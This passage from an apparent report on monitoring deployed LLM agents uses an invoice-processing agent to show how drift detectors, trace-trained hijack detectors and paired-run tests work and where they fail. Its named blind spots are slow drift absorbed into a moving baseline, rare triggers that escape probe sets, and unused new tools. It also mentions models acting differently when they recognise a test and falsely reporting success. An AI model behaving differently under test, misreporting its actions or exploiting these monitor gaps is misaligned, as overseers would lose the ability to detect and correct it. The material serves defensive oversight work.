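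Marín and Chaudhary cite Rath's *Agent Drift* (2026) as evidence that agents deteriorate within about a hundred operations. Rath reports that across 847 simulated workflows, drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions and the success rate fell from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures follow from assumptions about how agents deteriorate, not from measurements of deployed agents, so they can't confirm RiskGate's timescale. Marín and Chaudhary also say that both projects chose Kullback-Leibler divergence to detect drift in tool usage, but Rath uses a chi-squared statistic for drift in which tools an agent calls, and the divergence only for drift in the values it passes to them.

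Rath's proposed index combines 12 measures, including the similarity of outputs, the order of tool calls and how often people have to step in. Its baseline is very short, covering only the first 20 interactions of each workflow. If the invoice agent used the mail tool in 5% of interactions, there would be a 36% chance that the baseline contained no mail, in which case the first ordinary email would look like new behaviour.

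#### Detectors trained on traces

Other detectors learn from examples of normal and abnormal traces. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) tested several on a related problem, recognising sessions in which hostile text had taken over the agent. One detector scored a respectable 0.879 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. But if 2% of sessions were hijacked, it would raise about 12 false alarms for every genuine one, because normal sessions would be far more common. In the 11 earlier evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues reviewed, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the mixed test sets, which made the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice.

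The detectors also performed poorly when agents used unfamiliar tools. Once fewer than about half the calls went to tools from the training data, the detectors that had ranked best fell behind those that had ranked worst. Randomly hiding tool names during training largely fixed this. Without a fix like this, a detector trained on the invoice agent's four approved tools would be least reliable just after someone added others.

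#### Isolating one component

Comparing paired runs helps identify the cause of a change. *DriftGuard* (2026) uses this method to attribute changes in an agent's actions to its memory. It compares the next action in each run and counts a difference in the tool, arguments or order of execution as drift. It then examines the consequences separately, since a different action may be harmless.

The invoice company could do this by processing the same invoice with and without the suspicious note about bank details. If the account number in the payment draft consistently differs between the two runs over several pairs, the note is almost certainly responsible. This test only works for components the company can switch off or restore, such as a note in memory. The company can't rerun the invoice on last month's version of a model if the provider has withdrawn it.

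### Changes that leave little trace in behaviour

A new tool that the agent never calls doesn't change the tool-call shares or produce a span in a default trace. A probe sent straight to the model provider wouldn't reveal the tool either, because the probe wouldn't include the tool's description. Behaviour can also change sharply when the agent has gained no new abilities, as it did with Miao and colleagues' harmless formatting instructions.

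A monitor whose baseline moves can miss slow changes. Suppose the share of calls that send mail rises by one percentage point a week, from 5% to 15%, while the share that search the ledger falls by the same amount. Comparing each week with the previous one gives a divergence of less than 0.002 bits, far below the threshold. Comparing each week with the original baseline would raise an alarm in about the seventh week. However, a fixed baseline produces false alarms after every legitimate change until someone updates it.

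Stability Monitor keeps its baseline until it declares a change, then adopts the new behaviour as the baseline. This catches slow changes, but an unwelcome change triggers only one alarm before it becomes the baseline. For an agent that handles payments, it would be safer to reset the baseline only after a person has approved the change.

Rare triggers are even harder to detect. If a replaced model misbehaves on one invoice in 10,000, then 250 randomly chosen test invoices have only a 2.5% chance of including one that reveals it. Repeating a fixed set of probes won't reveal a trigger that isn't in them, such as a particular supplier's name, just as using more from the same bank of inputs didn't help ProbeID. Models also sometimes act differently when they recognise a test.

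### Probing for abilities

The company can use probes to look for abilities as well as changes. For example, to find out whether the invoice agent can release payments, the company could ask it to release one cent to another of the company's own accounts. If the accounting system records the release, the agent has the ability under its present configuration. The company needs this record because the model may report a success that didn't happen.

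A failure is much harder to interpret, and one possible cause is chance. If the agent succeeds in one attempt out of twenty, like the model that usually got its database queries wrong, ten independent attempts would all fail 60% of the time. The company would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success.

Repeating a test doesn't help if the agent fails because of the prompt. The agent might not act on "release this payment" but might release the payment when asked to "finish processing the invoice", or when an attacker's document supplies the exact tool call. From a hundred failures with one wording, the company learns little about how the agent would respond to another. The company should vary the instructions, the documents and the order of steps, and give the model any technical details that an attacker could supply.

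Recording where each attempt stopped also helps. If the model declined to try, the attempt reveals nothing about the agent's permissions, and another prompt or next month's model might not decline. A rejection by the accounting system is more informative because it doesn't depend on the model's choice.

The company can test abilities that depend mainly on permissions without involving the model. An engineer could use the agent's credential to send the release request directly. If the accounting system accepts it, the company only has to find out whether any of the agent's tools can send the same request. If the system refuses, that request is blocked for now, but the company would still have to check for other ways to get the same result, such as changing a draft's status from "waiting" to "released".
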